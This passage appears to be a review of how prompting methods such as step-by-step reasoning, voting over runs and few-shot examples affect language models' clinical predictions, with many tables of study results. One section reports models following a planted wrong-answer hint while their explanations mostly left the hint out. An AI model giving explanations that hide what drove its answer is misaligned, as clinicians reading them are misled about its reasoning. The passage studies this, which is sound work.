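DeepSeek-R1 reasons without being asked, so its loss of 2.1 points measures what the request added to its usual reasoning. The Qwen3 models separate the two effects, because their built-in reasoning can be on or off. These are their scores on the 87 clinical tasks:

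| Model size | Reasoning off, plain prompt | Reasoning off, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning on, plain prompt | Reasoning on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Turning on the built-in reasoning raised the score at all three model sizes, while adding a request for step-by-step reasoning lowered it in all six comparisons. These results suggest that a generic instruction is a poor way to get useful reasoning about clinical text, at least from Qwen3, and that a model trained to reason does better without one. The request lowered the middle-sized model's score by 6.5 points whether built-in reasoning was on or off, which may point to trouble with the answer format more than with the reasoning.

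Elsewhere, asking for step-by-step reasoning has made less difference to reasoning models. QwQ-32B's balanced accuracy on the abstracts stayed at 0.71, and o1-preview's exam score differed by less than a point between prompts that asked it to be careful and prompts that asked it to be quick. Some of the smaller reasoning models that Khalid and colleagues tested improved, but a larger one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, fell from 0.77 to 0.73.

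By late 2026, researchers were finding it hard to get answers without reasoning to use as a comparison. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Asking for only the answer doesn't reliably prevent reasoning either. When they told 29 open models not to show any working under any circumstances, the models still wrote long answers a third of the time.

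They also tested Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, on 398 maths problems with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the answer, the model still wrote at length on 79% of the problems, and chain-of-thought added only 2.7 points. They then wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room to reason. Compared with these forced answers, chain-of-thought added 16.0 points, so most of its benefit was already present in the answers that were supposed to contain no reasoning.

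Wu and colleagues' plain prompt forbade explanations, but a model could still give them. Their study is therefore better evidence about which instruction to write than about whether reasoning itself does harm.

Examples can also interfere with reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues showed their open models five solved maths questions with answers only, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. A hospital whose prompt includes labelled cases without reasoning may unintentionally turn off the model's reasoning.

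There is little evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning helps 2026 models predict patient outcomes. Kuo and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Instant once with each prompt and found no improvement in how well it ranked patients. In exam tests from October, Freyer and colleagues found only small, unreliable changes when they raised the reasoning effort of three current models. Neither study shows whether a flagship model predicts death or readmission better when it reasons longer.

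### What clinicians made of the reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning might still be useful if it let a doctor check the answer. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), fertility specialists with more than ten years' experience each rated the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 200 patients at a Chinese hospital. They didn't know which prompt had produced which text. The model received the doctors' diagnosis and treatment plan along with each patient's record and had to write reasoning that led to the plan, so the ratings measure only how well it justified a known decision.

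One prompt had no examples. Another had five random examples with brief reasoning by experts. The last had six examples that physicians had chosen to cover the main kinds of treatment, with detailed reasoning. The average ratings out of 5 were:

| Prompt | Logic and clarity | Use of the patient's information | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| Five random examples | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 |
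| Six chosen examples | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 |

Random examples slightly improved the logic and the use of information but made no reliable difference to accuracy. The chosen examples were better on all three measures. They differed from the random ones in variety, depth and number, so the study doesn't show which difference mattered most. Depth probably played a part, because the random examples were all standard or near-standard IVF cases and still didn't help with IVF patients.

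Some of the errors were serious, even though the model had been given the conclusion it had to reach. One couple carried a genetic disorder and planned to have their embryos tested. In such cases, the laboratory must inject a single sperm into each egg so that stray DNA doesn't contaminate the test. Without the chosen examples, the model wrote that conventional IVF would be enough because the man's sperm was normal. The specialists noticed such errors, but GPT-4o, which rated the same texts by the same criteria, gave every prompt between 3.96 and 4.00 on every measure.

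### Do the reasons reflect the decision?

A model's written reasoning can be sound without being what produced its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. They blanked out the content of one reasoning step at a time from the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The result is ambiguous because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may have used the removed clue and still reached the same answer from the others.

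In their other test, which is harder to dismiss, they added a line to the question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. GPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, though all three got at least 86% of the questions right without the hint. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When an explanation left out the hint, a doctor reading it would have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

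The study is small and, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes, covers only multiple-choice questions, not free-text records that follow a patient over time. Correct answers also don't guarantee faithful explanations. On 150 MedQA questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful to what drove the answer than explanations for wrong ones.

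In outcome prediction, a model's reasoning can contradict its answer. Cao and colleagues read 80 readmission predictions from KARE, an earlier system trained to write its reasoning as well as a prediction, and found that the reasoning didn't match the prediction in 40% of them. The mismatch rate was 7.5% for their own system, ReMedi, which learned from reasoning paired with the matching answer.

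## Does combining several answers help?

A model that writes out its reasoning may make different mistakes each time, and a vote over several attempts can cancel them out. Voting has brought large gains on maths problems but small ones on clinical tasks, where runs of one model tend to repeat the same error. Better results have come from giving a language model the risk estimate from a model trained on local patients.

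### What to combine

The best-known method is self-consistency. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one chain and 74.4% with 40. Five or ten chains gave most of the gain.

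A team can also vary the prompt and take a vote over the answers. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the examples 40 times, and voting raised another Google model's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 sampled chains instead raised it to 27.7%.

For a risk score, averaging the probabilities from several runs makes more sense than counting votes. A team can also combine different models, which are less likely than repeated runs of one model to make the same mistakes.

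### What a vote does to accuracy

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about a patient correctly in 70% of runs, and the runs are independent. A vote over five runs is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If the model is right in only 40% of runs, the same sum gives 0.32. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours.

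The 70% in this calculation has to be the chance of a right answer for that one patient. A model with 70% accuracy across a ward may do much better on some patients than on others, and the vote then has a different effect:

| Chance of a right answer in one run | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a five-run vote |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every patient | 70% | 84% |
| 90% for half the patients, 50% for the rest | 70% | 75% |
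| 100% for 70 patients in 100, 0% for the rest | 70% | 70% |
| 100% for half the patients, 40% for the rest | 70% | 66% |

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how voting affects accuracy on individual questions, using two small models and 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 answers lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because a few questions gained a great deal. The questions were very hard for these models, so voting would probably lower accuracy on a smaller share of questions in easier tasks.

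Voting can pick the correct answer even when the model is usually wrong, provided that its wrong answers differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time, where the correct answer still wins if the other 70% of answers are spread over many values. This can happen with maths problems, but on a yes-or-no question all the wrong answers are the same, so voting fails if the model is usually wrong.

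### Errors that the runs share

Real runs aren't independent, since they come from the same model reading the same record. Take the error in each patient's risk score, and let s² be its variance in one run and r the correlation between the errors of two runs. The variance of the error after averaging m runs is:

s²(r + (1 − r)/m)

If the standard deviation of the error is 10 percentage points and the correlation r between the errors of different runs is 0.8, averaging five runs gives a variance of 100 × (0.8 + 0.2/5), or 84, and a standard deviation of 9.2 points. An unlimited number of runs would only reduce the standard deviation to 8.9 points. If the errors were independent, five runs would reduce it to 4.5. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias, so if a model overstates every patient's risk by 20 points, the average of its runs will too.

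Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to a question were the same. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On the science questions that Bahuguna used, the rate rose from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning also left fewer questions on which most attempts were wrong, and on maths problems the two effects roughly cancelled out.

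Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, across eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Five runs, six scores

Five Yes/No answers give only six possible scores, so patients with different risks often tie. Suppose one patient draws a Yes in 2% of runs and another in 10%. The second is at higher risk according to the model, but there is a 53% chance that both get five Noes and tie. Since most patients survive, many on a ward would tie at zero.

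A share from so few runs is also imprecise. Four "high risk" answers in five runs are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, but the tutorial by Liu and colleagues treats that result as grounds for more confidence.

Averaging stated percentages keeps more detail. If a model always answers in multiples of 5%, the average of five answers can be any multiple of 1%. When the model answers without reasoning and the probability of the answer word is available, repeating the same prompt is unnecessary, because at a temperature of 1 the share of Yes answers over many runs would converge on that probability.

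### What can replace option shuffling

Medprompt shuffled the answer options between runs so that a preference for one position would cancel out. Such preferences can be strong. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which the majority vote's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the options were reordered.

For a yes-or-no prediction, the prompt writer can reverse the question instead of shuffling a list of diagnoses, then average the two results. When asked whether the invented cancer patient will die within 90 days, the model gives Yes a probability of 0.62. When asked whether she will still be alive after 90 days, it gives Yes 0.54, which implies a 0.46 risk of death. The two risk estimates average 0.54. If the model overestimates Yes by about 8 percentage points whatever the question, averaging cancels the error.

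The swap can't correct a model that overestimates the risk of death, because the model will do so under both wordings. In a few-shot prompt, reordering the examples evens out the influence of the last one but doesn't change the mix of outcomes. Changing the examples between runs can also vary the mix.

### How often identical runs disagree

In Li (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash assessed and predicted the condition of 111 patients with knee osteoarthritis in three separate runs. The runs agreed exactly for only 31.5% of patients on one measure and 6.3% on the other. Yet the intraclass correlations, which compare the spread between runs with the spread between patients, were 0.982 and 0.965. Both can be true because small differences between runs prevent exact agreement without hiding the larger differences between patients, as with scores of 40, 41 and 43 for one patient and 12, 11 and 13 for another.

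Averaging such runs would probably add little, because they differ much less from each other than from the truth. The model's predictions of a symptom score six months ahead were off by 5.92 to 6.58 points on average. Predictions that assumed no change were off by 5.43 points, and a physician's were off by 3.86.

When a threshold turns a score into a decision, small differences between runs can change the decision. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, had models estimate from other questionnaires whether a student would score above the cut-off on a depression scale. They made ten identical calls for each of 2,258 students. GPT-5.4 mini's estimates fell on both sides of the 0.5 threshold for 23.6% of students, compared with 1.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two models had different prompts, which may explain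 part of the gap.

GPT-5.4 mini changed its answer more often for students whose median probability was near the threshold. All 47 students within 0.05 of the threshold got both answers, compared with 51 of the 1,497 who were at least 0.20 away.

Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 hardly helped. In a sample of 400 students, GPT-5.4 mini was inconsistent for 16.5% at 0.1 and 15.5% at 0. Small variations remain at temperature 0 because companies process many users' requests together and because of rounding in the arithmetic, according to *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*. In its tests on kidney disease at temperature 0, full agreement across three identical queries ranged from 60% for DeepSeek to 89% for Grok.

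A model's overall score can stay about the same between runs even when its answers for individual patients change, because one answer may go from wrong to right while another goes from right to wrong. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), whose text benchmark includes predictions of death and readmission, the overall F1 of GPT-5.6 Sol had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points over five runs, which doesn't rule out changes in individual answers.

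### What voting gained on clinical tasks

In an early test, Sivarajkumar and colleagues combined different prompts instead of repeated runs, taking a majority vote over five types of prompt on their five language tasks. Across 15 combinations of task and model, the vote matched the best single prompt once and did worse 14 times. When GPT-3.5 had to work out which earlier word a phrase referred to, two of the five prompts scored 0.94, but the vote scored 0.74 because the three weaker prompts could outvote them. Giving good and bad prompts an equal vote would cause the same problem with newer models.

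Voting over repeated runs has scored slightly higher than a single run. In the depression study, a vote over GPT-5.4 mini's ten calls raised macro-F1 from 0.7296, the average for a single call, to 0.7343. The interval for the difference runs from −0.0015 to 0.0110, so there may be no real gain. Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely changed its answer, gained 0.0014.

Results on diagnosis are mixed. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* repeated each of 94 cases up to 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 46 correct diagnoses to 52 with a vote across ten runs. Gemini 3 Pro went from 70 to 68 with a vote across 20, and neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4o changed significantly.

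On medical exam questions, voting may help a well-prepared model most. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, compared Google's Gemma models with MedGemma, versions with extra medical training. MedGemma led by 4.6 points when the models answered directly, and by 15.7 points when they reasoned in writing and the answer was chosen by a vote across five runs. Voting should in theory widen the lead, but some of the increase must come from the written reasoning, which the direct prompt lacked.

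Using different models makes the combined answers more varied. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined the ranked diagnoses of five language models. The combined list had the correct diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model's list did, but its first-ranked diagnosis was correct only as often as the best model's. Matching the best model is still useful to a team that doesn't know which model is best for its cases.

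### Adding a trained model's estimate

A model trained on a hospital's own patients makes different mistakes from a language model, so the two are good candidates for combining. In an early version of this, Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (*XAI4LLM*, 2024) told ChatGPT which measurements matter for heart disease, according to trained models. Across 920 patient records, the trained models generally performed better than ChatGPT, but the gap narrowed when the prompt also included examples.

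Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, put the trained model's estimate itself in the prompt. They had 767 patients with lung cancer and wanted to know before surgery whether the cancer had reached lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, as it had in 13.6% of them. The prompt told the language model to estimate the risk from the patient's data alone, then to revise it in light of the trained model's figure and the overall rate. They ran each prompt five times and averaged the answers. The table shows AUROC and average precision, which rewards ranking the few positive patients near the top:

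| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano alone, range over five runs | 0.737 to 0.750 | 0.296 to 0.321 |
| GPT-5.4 nano alone, average of five runs | 0.749 | 0.335 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.752 | 0.402 |
| Four trained models combined | 0.767 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with the random forest's estimate, average of five runs | 0.781 | 0.415 |

Averaging GPT-5.4 nano's answers matched its best single run on AUROC and slightly beat it on average precision. This is useful because nobody knows in advance which run will be best. Adding the random forest's estimate helped more.

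The 0.781 somewhat overstates the method's performance, since Yu and colleagues picked it from 48 combinations of language model, trained model and averaging rule. The results across all the pairings are better evidence. With the five answers averaged, all 12 pairings of a language model with a trained model had a higher AUROC than the trained model alone, by 0.011 to 0.029. Many of these gains were not statistically significant, and all come from the same patients at one hospital.

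The study also lacks a simple control that combines the language model's own score with the random forest's using a fitted formula, outside the prompt. Such a formula brought a small gain when Zhan and colleagues predicted cancer deaths. Without that control in the lymph node study, it isn't clear that the random forest's estimate needs to be in the prompt.

### Is it worth the extra runs?

Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and combining too few runs can lower accuracy. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a three-run vote roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on graduate-level science questions and 0.2 points on a commonsense test.

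Voting only on doubtful cases can reduce computation. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested this with small models on maths problems, where voting on every prompt turned a correct first answer into a wrong one 3% to 10.5% of the time. Computation fell by 36% to 79% when signals from the first answer determined whether to vote. Bahuguna found a similar reduction by stopping early when the first eight answers mostly agreed, but no gain in accuracy over voting on everything.

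In clinical prediction, a person could review the doubtful cases instead. Yang and colleagues calculated that referring every student whose median probability was within 0.10 of the threshold would send 7.8% of students for review and catch 31% of GPT-5.4 mini's inconsistent cases. Widening the band to 0.20 would catch 90% but send a third of students for review. Finding the median took ten calls per student, so this saves no computation unless a single call can identify the borderline cases nearly as well.

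## Why does a prompt that helps on one clinical task fail on another?

Medprompt combines examples similar to the question, written reasoning and a vote among several answers, and each part raised GPT-4's scores on medical exams. On clinical decisions, the same combination has helped a model choose diagnostic tests but worsened its lists of possible diagnoses. A prompt seems to help when it supplies something the model lacks, such as the form of the answer or a hospital's labelling rule. Future outcomes mostly depend on information that a few examples can't supply.

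### Five decisions about one patient

*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested Medprompt on 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case gives the patient's history and physical examination, then asks for up to five decisions: the possible diagnoses, the immediate steps, the diagnostic tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. For each decision, the model picks one or more correct options from a list, after seeing the correct answers to the earlier decisions. A model that overlooked pancreatic cancer at the start would therefore still see it named before choosing tests, which wouldn't happen on a real ward.

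Chai and Zomorrodi used GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's built-in reasoning switched off. With a plain prompt, all three models were nearly perfect on the final diagnosis, so they left that decision out when they evaluated Medprompt. All three models did worst at choosing medical tests.

The Medprompt version showed three solved cases with reasoning that the model had written itself, and combined three runs with shuffled options. The examples were either the most similar cases or random ones. With similar examples, GPT-4o's score for choosing tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, Llama's rose by 17.9 points and Gemini's by 13.5. Random examples also helped GPT-4o and Llama choose tests, but not Gemini.

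Examples mostly lowered scores on the other decisions. GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0% with similar examples. Gemini also got markedly worse at this, and Llama got worse at choosing treatments, whether the examples were similar or random. Similar examples did not reliably work better than random ones.

### How much can 36 cases show?

Only a few of these differences were statistically significant. Chai and Zomorrodi set aside about 30% of the cases for each decision as examples. For decisions about tests, that left about 15 of 21 cases for evaluation, so GPT-4o's gain of 19.9 points amounts to about three cases. For decisions about immediate steps, it left about seven of ten.

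The comparison of similar and random examples is weaker still. Medprompt originally searched more than 10,000 exam questions for close matches. In this study, the pool for the task of choosing tests held about six cases, so three random examples would on average include half of the three most similar ones. The pool for the immediate-steps task held about three cases, so both variants would show the same examples.

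The score is the share of correct options that the model picked, and it doesn't penalise wrong picks. If five of ten listed tests are right for a patient, a model that picks only three of those five scores 60%, while a model that picks all ten scores 100%. GPT-4o scored 30.8% on tests, so it probably picked too few. Solved cases with longer lists might have led it to pick more without improving its judgement about which tests matter. Chai and Zomorrodi report precision, which does penalise wrong picks, in a supplement.

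The way the cases were split probably worked against Medprompt. A case went into the example pool if the model reached the right answer by reasoning step by step, and into the test set if it didn't. The test set therefore had disproportionately many cases on which written reasoning had already failed, and Medprompt relies on written reasoning while the plain prompt doesn't. This makes Medprompt's gain on tests more believable and its losses elsewhere less so.

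The study also tested Medprompt only as a whole, so its results don't show whether the examples, the reasoning or the vote caused a given change. They are good evidence that a prompting method for exams doesn't automatically work for clinical decisions, but only weak evidence about which decisions the method suits.

### The same recipe with other models

Medprompt's gains on exams did carry over to some open models. Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMedLM*, added its components one at a time to Yi 34B, a general model with 34 billion parameters. *Small Model Syndrome* did much the same with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Their accuracies on MedQA were:

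| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 47.4% | 58.4% |
| Random examples, answers only | 41.7% | 61.5% |
| Random examples with reasoning | 60.7% | 66.6% |
| Similar examples with reasoning | 61.3% | 69.5% |
| The same, with a vote over shuffled options | not tested | 72.6% |
| Reasoning without examples | 64.0% | not tested |

Every step helped Yi, which finished ahead of Meditron, an open model with extra medical training that scored 70.2%. The smaller Llama lost almost six points when the prompt showed examples with answers but no reasoning. Written reasoning brought the largest gain for both models.

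Even for Yi, the pattern didn't hold on every exam. On the medical subjects of MMLU, adding reasoning to the random examples lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 75.2%, and switching to similar examples then raised it to 78.7%.

Clinical prediction gives a less tidy picture. Zhu and colleagues compared two prompts for predicting death from structured records. The basic prompt listed the patient's values. The fuller one added units, normal ranges and in-context examples. They tried both on Covid-19 patients from Tongji Hospital and on MIMIC-IV patients from Boston. The table shows AUROC with the basic prompt, then with the fuller one:

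| Model | Tongji | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.968 → 0.957 | 0.770 → 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.906 → 0.856 | 0.737 → 0.840 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.896 → 0.897 | 0.781 → 0.769 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 0.777 → 0.853 | 0.732 → 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 → 0.798 | 0.707 → 0.616 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.656 → 0.760 | 0.635 → 0.578 |

The fuller prompt helped the three small models at Tongji and hurt them in Boston. It hurt GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 at Tongji but helped them in Boston. A team that tested only one hospital's patients would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other's. The Boston results are much less certain, though, because only 17 of the 200 test patients there died, compared with 91 of 200 at Tongji.

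The journal version, published in April 2026, tests the parts of the fuller prompt separately. With units and normal ranges but no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.762 in Boston, no better than with the basic prompt. Adding the examples raised the score to 0.860. Zhu and colleagues call this result zero-shot, although the usual definition excludes prompts with examples. Examples helped a strong model rank patients here, but not in Zhan and colleagues' cancer study, where the prompt already contained a full discharge summary.

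### When the answer isn't in the record

The most obvious explanation for why a prompt may not transfer between extraction and prediction is that the answer to an extraction task is already in the text, while the answer to a prediction task depends on what happens later.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well models predict death in hospital from two kinds of records. DeepSeek models scored almost 0.98 on discharge summaries, which still hinted at the outcome after the researchers had deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased". The researchers treat this test as document classification rather than prediction. When the models read only notes from the first 24 hours of a stay, in MIMIC-III, the best score was 0.908. A prompt developed on discharge summaries could score very well there and still disappoint on first-day notes.

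But this can't explain why Medprompt helped with one decision and hurt others in Chai and Zomorrodi's study. All their questions have an answer key written by editors, and none asks about a future event.

### Room for improvement

Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that a prompt helps most where the model was initially weakest. Exam results fit this, at least when gains are measured in percentage points. With the full recipe, Llama 2 70B went from 46.4% to 67.2% on MedQA, a gain of 20.8 points. Yi started higher and gained 14.2 points, and GPT-4 started at 81.7% and gained 8.5.

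The models rank differently when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed. The recipe removed 46% of GPT-4's errors, 39% of Llama 2's and 34% of Yi's. So a low starting score leaves more points to gain, but it doesn't make a model better at using the prompt.

A prompt also has to be able to fix the cause of a low score. GPT-4o may have done badly at choosing tests because it picked too few, which three solved cases in the prompt can correct. But much of what decides readmission isn't in the patient's record, and in Cao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted readmission about as well as chance with every prompt.

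### Learning the form of the answer

Some low scores come from answers in the wrong form. *Reliability-Oriented Multilingual Orthopedic Diagnosis* (2026) asked models to sort patients into a fixed set of orthopaedic categories. Without examples, the models often wrote a plausible diagnosis as free text, and forcing these answers into the categories added errors. One DeepSeek model got only 25.6% right in English.

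In *CliniBench*, Grundmann, Fast and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this problem examples can solve. They gave open models the parts of a MIMIC-IV note that a doctor would have on admission, without the hospital course, the test results or the discharge diagnosis. The models had to predict 20 discharge diagnoses. A program forced the answers into a valid list and matched each diagnosis to the closest official code.

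Without examples, only 5% of the diagnoses written by Qwen2-72B, the best of the models overall, matched an official description word for word. This rose to 32% with one example, 51% with three and 63% with five. The model had evidently seen the official wording in training but needed a reminder to use it. Its predictions improved much less. The table gives results for general hospital stays. "Main diagnosis" is the share of patients whose main diagnosis was on the list:

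| Prompt or model | Main diagnosis | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.6% | 11.1% | 27.2% |
| Five random examples | 41.6% | 12.3% | 18.9% |
| Five similar examples | 53.0% | 15.8% | 25.3% |
| Five patients with the most similar diagnoses | 62.6% | 20.8% | 32.0% |
| GatorTronS, trained on local notes | 80.9% | 22.7% | 30.5% |

Similar examples clearly beat random ones. This is the strongest evidence so far for choosing similar examples in any diagnostic task. Compared with no examples, they improved precision but left the main diagnosis almost unchanged. Examples also seem to have narrowed the answers. Grundmann and colleagues read 20 poor predictions for each set-up and found that the model often listed near-synonyms, such as lung cancer and lung carcinoma, especially when the prompt contained examples.

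The row for the most similar diagnoses is an upper bound that can't be used as a method in practice, because finding those patients required knowing the right answers. It shows that better examples could help a good deal, but the text of an admission note is a poor guide to which patients would make good examples.

A model can also give correctly formatted answers that don't distinguish between patients. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?*, El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026) asked three small models whether French heart-failure patients would die within three months of leaving hospital. Qwen2.5-7B often added explanations and lists, so they also ran it with its output restricted to 0 for survival or 1 for death. With this restriction, it predicted death for every patient when given structured data.

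Mistral-7B predicted survival for every patient when it was given their values in a table. When the researchers rewrote the same values as sentences, it predicted death for most patients. The rewriting changed the answers for hundreds of patients, but the model was no better at distinguishing those who survived from those who died.

### Rates that the model can't know

A model may interpret a patient's record well but lack information about how common the outcome is at a particular hospital. The clearest figures come from *MedJev*, where the model ranked patients well by their risk of dying in hospital, but its predicted risks differed from the observed rates by about 29 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.286). Fitting two parameters on 50 to 200 labelled patients reduced this error to 0.007.

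A two-number correction typically stretches the model's log-odds by one number and shifts them by the other:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

If a is 1 and b is −2.2, a risk of 0.50 becomes 0.10 and a risk of 0.80 becomes 0.31. The ranking of the risks doesn't change as long as a is positive. On exam questions, which don't require knowing a local death rate, the same model's calibration error was at most 0.063 without any correction.

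Examples in a prompt can play the part of this correction, but crudely. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), Gemini classified the same 30 patients with 0, 5, 10 and 15 examples. The printed percentages imply that 15 of them were truly positive, and they can be turned back into patients:

| Examples | Flagged | True positives | False alarms | Accuracy |
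|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 60.0% |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 5 | 70.0% |
| 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 76.7% |
| 15 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 80.0% |

Accuracy rose steadily, and because half of the patients were positive, balanced accuracy rose with it. But the model may only have become stricter about calling patients positive, as in the cancer study, without ranking patients any better. The rise from 60% to 80% amounts to six of the 30 patients. If a team wanted to catch as many high-risk patients as possible, the prompt without examples would be the best of the four, since it missed only one.

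A model's predictions of length of stay can be far off when it doesn't know local practice. At Tongji, where stays in the test data averaged 7.1 days, GPT-4o had to predict the days remaining. Its predictions were off by an average of 14.6 days with the basic prompt and 17.9 with the fuller one. Predicting zero days every time would have been off by an average of no more than about seven days. A conventional model trained on ten labelled patients was off by an average of 4.1 days.

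### Does a longer prompt distract the model?

Chai and Zomorrodi attribute the losses to longer, more rigid prompts drawing the model's attention away from the patient. Zhan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since most of the harm from examples disappeared when they condensed the notes.

The content of the added text matters at least as much as its length, so length alone can't be the explanation. In Chai and Zomorrodi's study, similar additions to the prompt helped GPT-4o choose tests but hurt its list of diagnoses. In CliniBench, the model found the main diagnosis for 41.6% of patients when given five random notes and 53.0% when given five similar notes, though both sets take up about 3,400 tokens.

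Extra text can make predictions worse even when all of it concerns the right patient. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a discharge summary, the structured record, or both. For death in hospital, the AUROC was 0.976 with the summary, 0.813 with the structured record and 0.920 with both. For 30-day readmission, the corresponding scores were 0.863, 0.657 and 0.738. Adding the structured record pulled predictions towards that weaker source, much as the outcomes of similar patients did in the cancer study. El Khettari and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale. All three of their models scored lower with notes and structured data together than with notes alone.

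Whether a prompt helps on a new task depends on what it adds that the model doesn't already have. If the model gives answers in the wrong format, an example or a clearer instruction can fix that. If the threshold for a positive prediction is wrong, tuning it on a separate set of labelled patients can correct it more precisely than adding examples to the prompt. If the record doesn't contain the relevant facts, rewording the prompt won't help.

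### Prompted models and trained models on clinical notes

How good, then, is prompting at predicting outcomes compared with a model trained on local records? For notes, the answer depends on the task and on the size of the prompted model. The table shows the best prompted model in each comparison next to the best model that the researchers trained on the hospital's own notes:

| Task | Measure | Prompted | Trained |
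|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, notes from the first 24 hours | AUROC | 0.908 | 0.880 |
| Death in hospital, discharge summary | AUROC | 0.979 | 0.915 |
| Readmission or death within 30 days, discharge summary | AUROC | 0.876 | 0.778 |
| Death within three months, French heart-failure notes | F1 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Main diagnosis among 20 guesses, admission notes | Share found | 54% | 81% |

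The upper three rows come from Zhu and colleagues, who conclude that current language models beat trained models on notes. That conclusion is too strong for the first row, the only one where the task is to predict death in hospital before it happens. Its test set has only 200 patients and 20 deaths, so a gap of 0.028 could easily be due to chance.

The trained models were also at a disadvantage because, according to the preprint, they processed at most 512 tokens of each note, while the prompted models could process 8,192. In a long discharge summary, the first 512 tokens may cover only the patient's history. A fairer conclusion is that large prompted models do about as well as trained ones at this task, which is impressive for models that had no local labels. A zero-shot prompt also matched classifiers trained on hundreds of patients when tested on the Boston cancer patients.

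The readmission score of 0.876 is far above the 0.65 to 0.69 that *MedJev* reported, partly because Zhu and colleagues counted death within 30 days as a readmission, and deaths are easier to predict from a discharge summary. Scores also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.873 on this task, while DeepSeek-R1, which had the best score for death, scored only 0.582. Five clinicians rated the best model's reasoning 2.80 out of 5 for accuracy and safety on readmission, compared with 4.30 on death.

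El Khettari and colleagues' results look much worse for prompting. About 11% of their 2,254 hospital stays ended in death within three months of discharge. Predicting death for every patient would therefore give a precision of 0.11, a recall of 1 and an F1 of:

2 × 0.11 × 1 / (0.11 + 1) = 0.20

The best prompted model, MedGemma 4B, scored 0.26 using notes. It flagged only about 5% of patients, including 19% of those who died. A classifier trained on text from the same hospital scored 0.40, and one that combined text with structured data scored 0.48.

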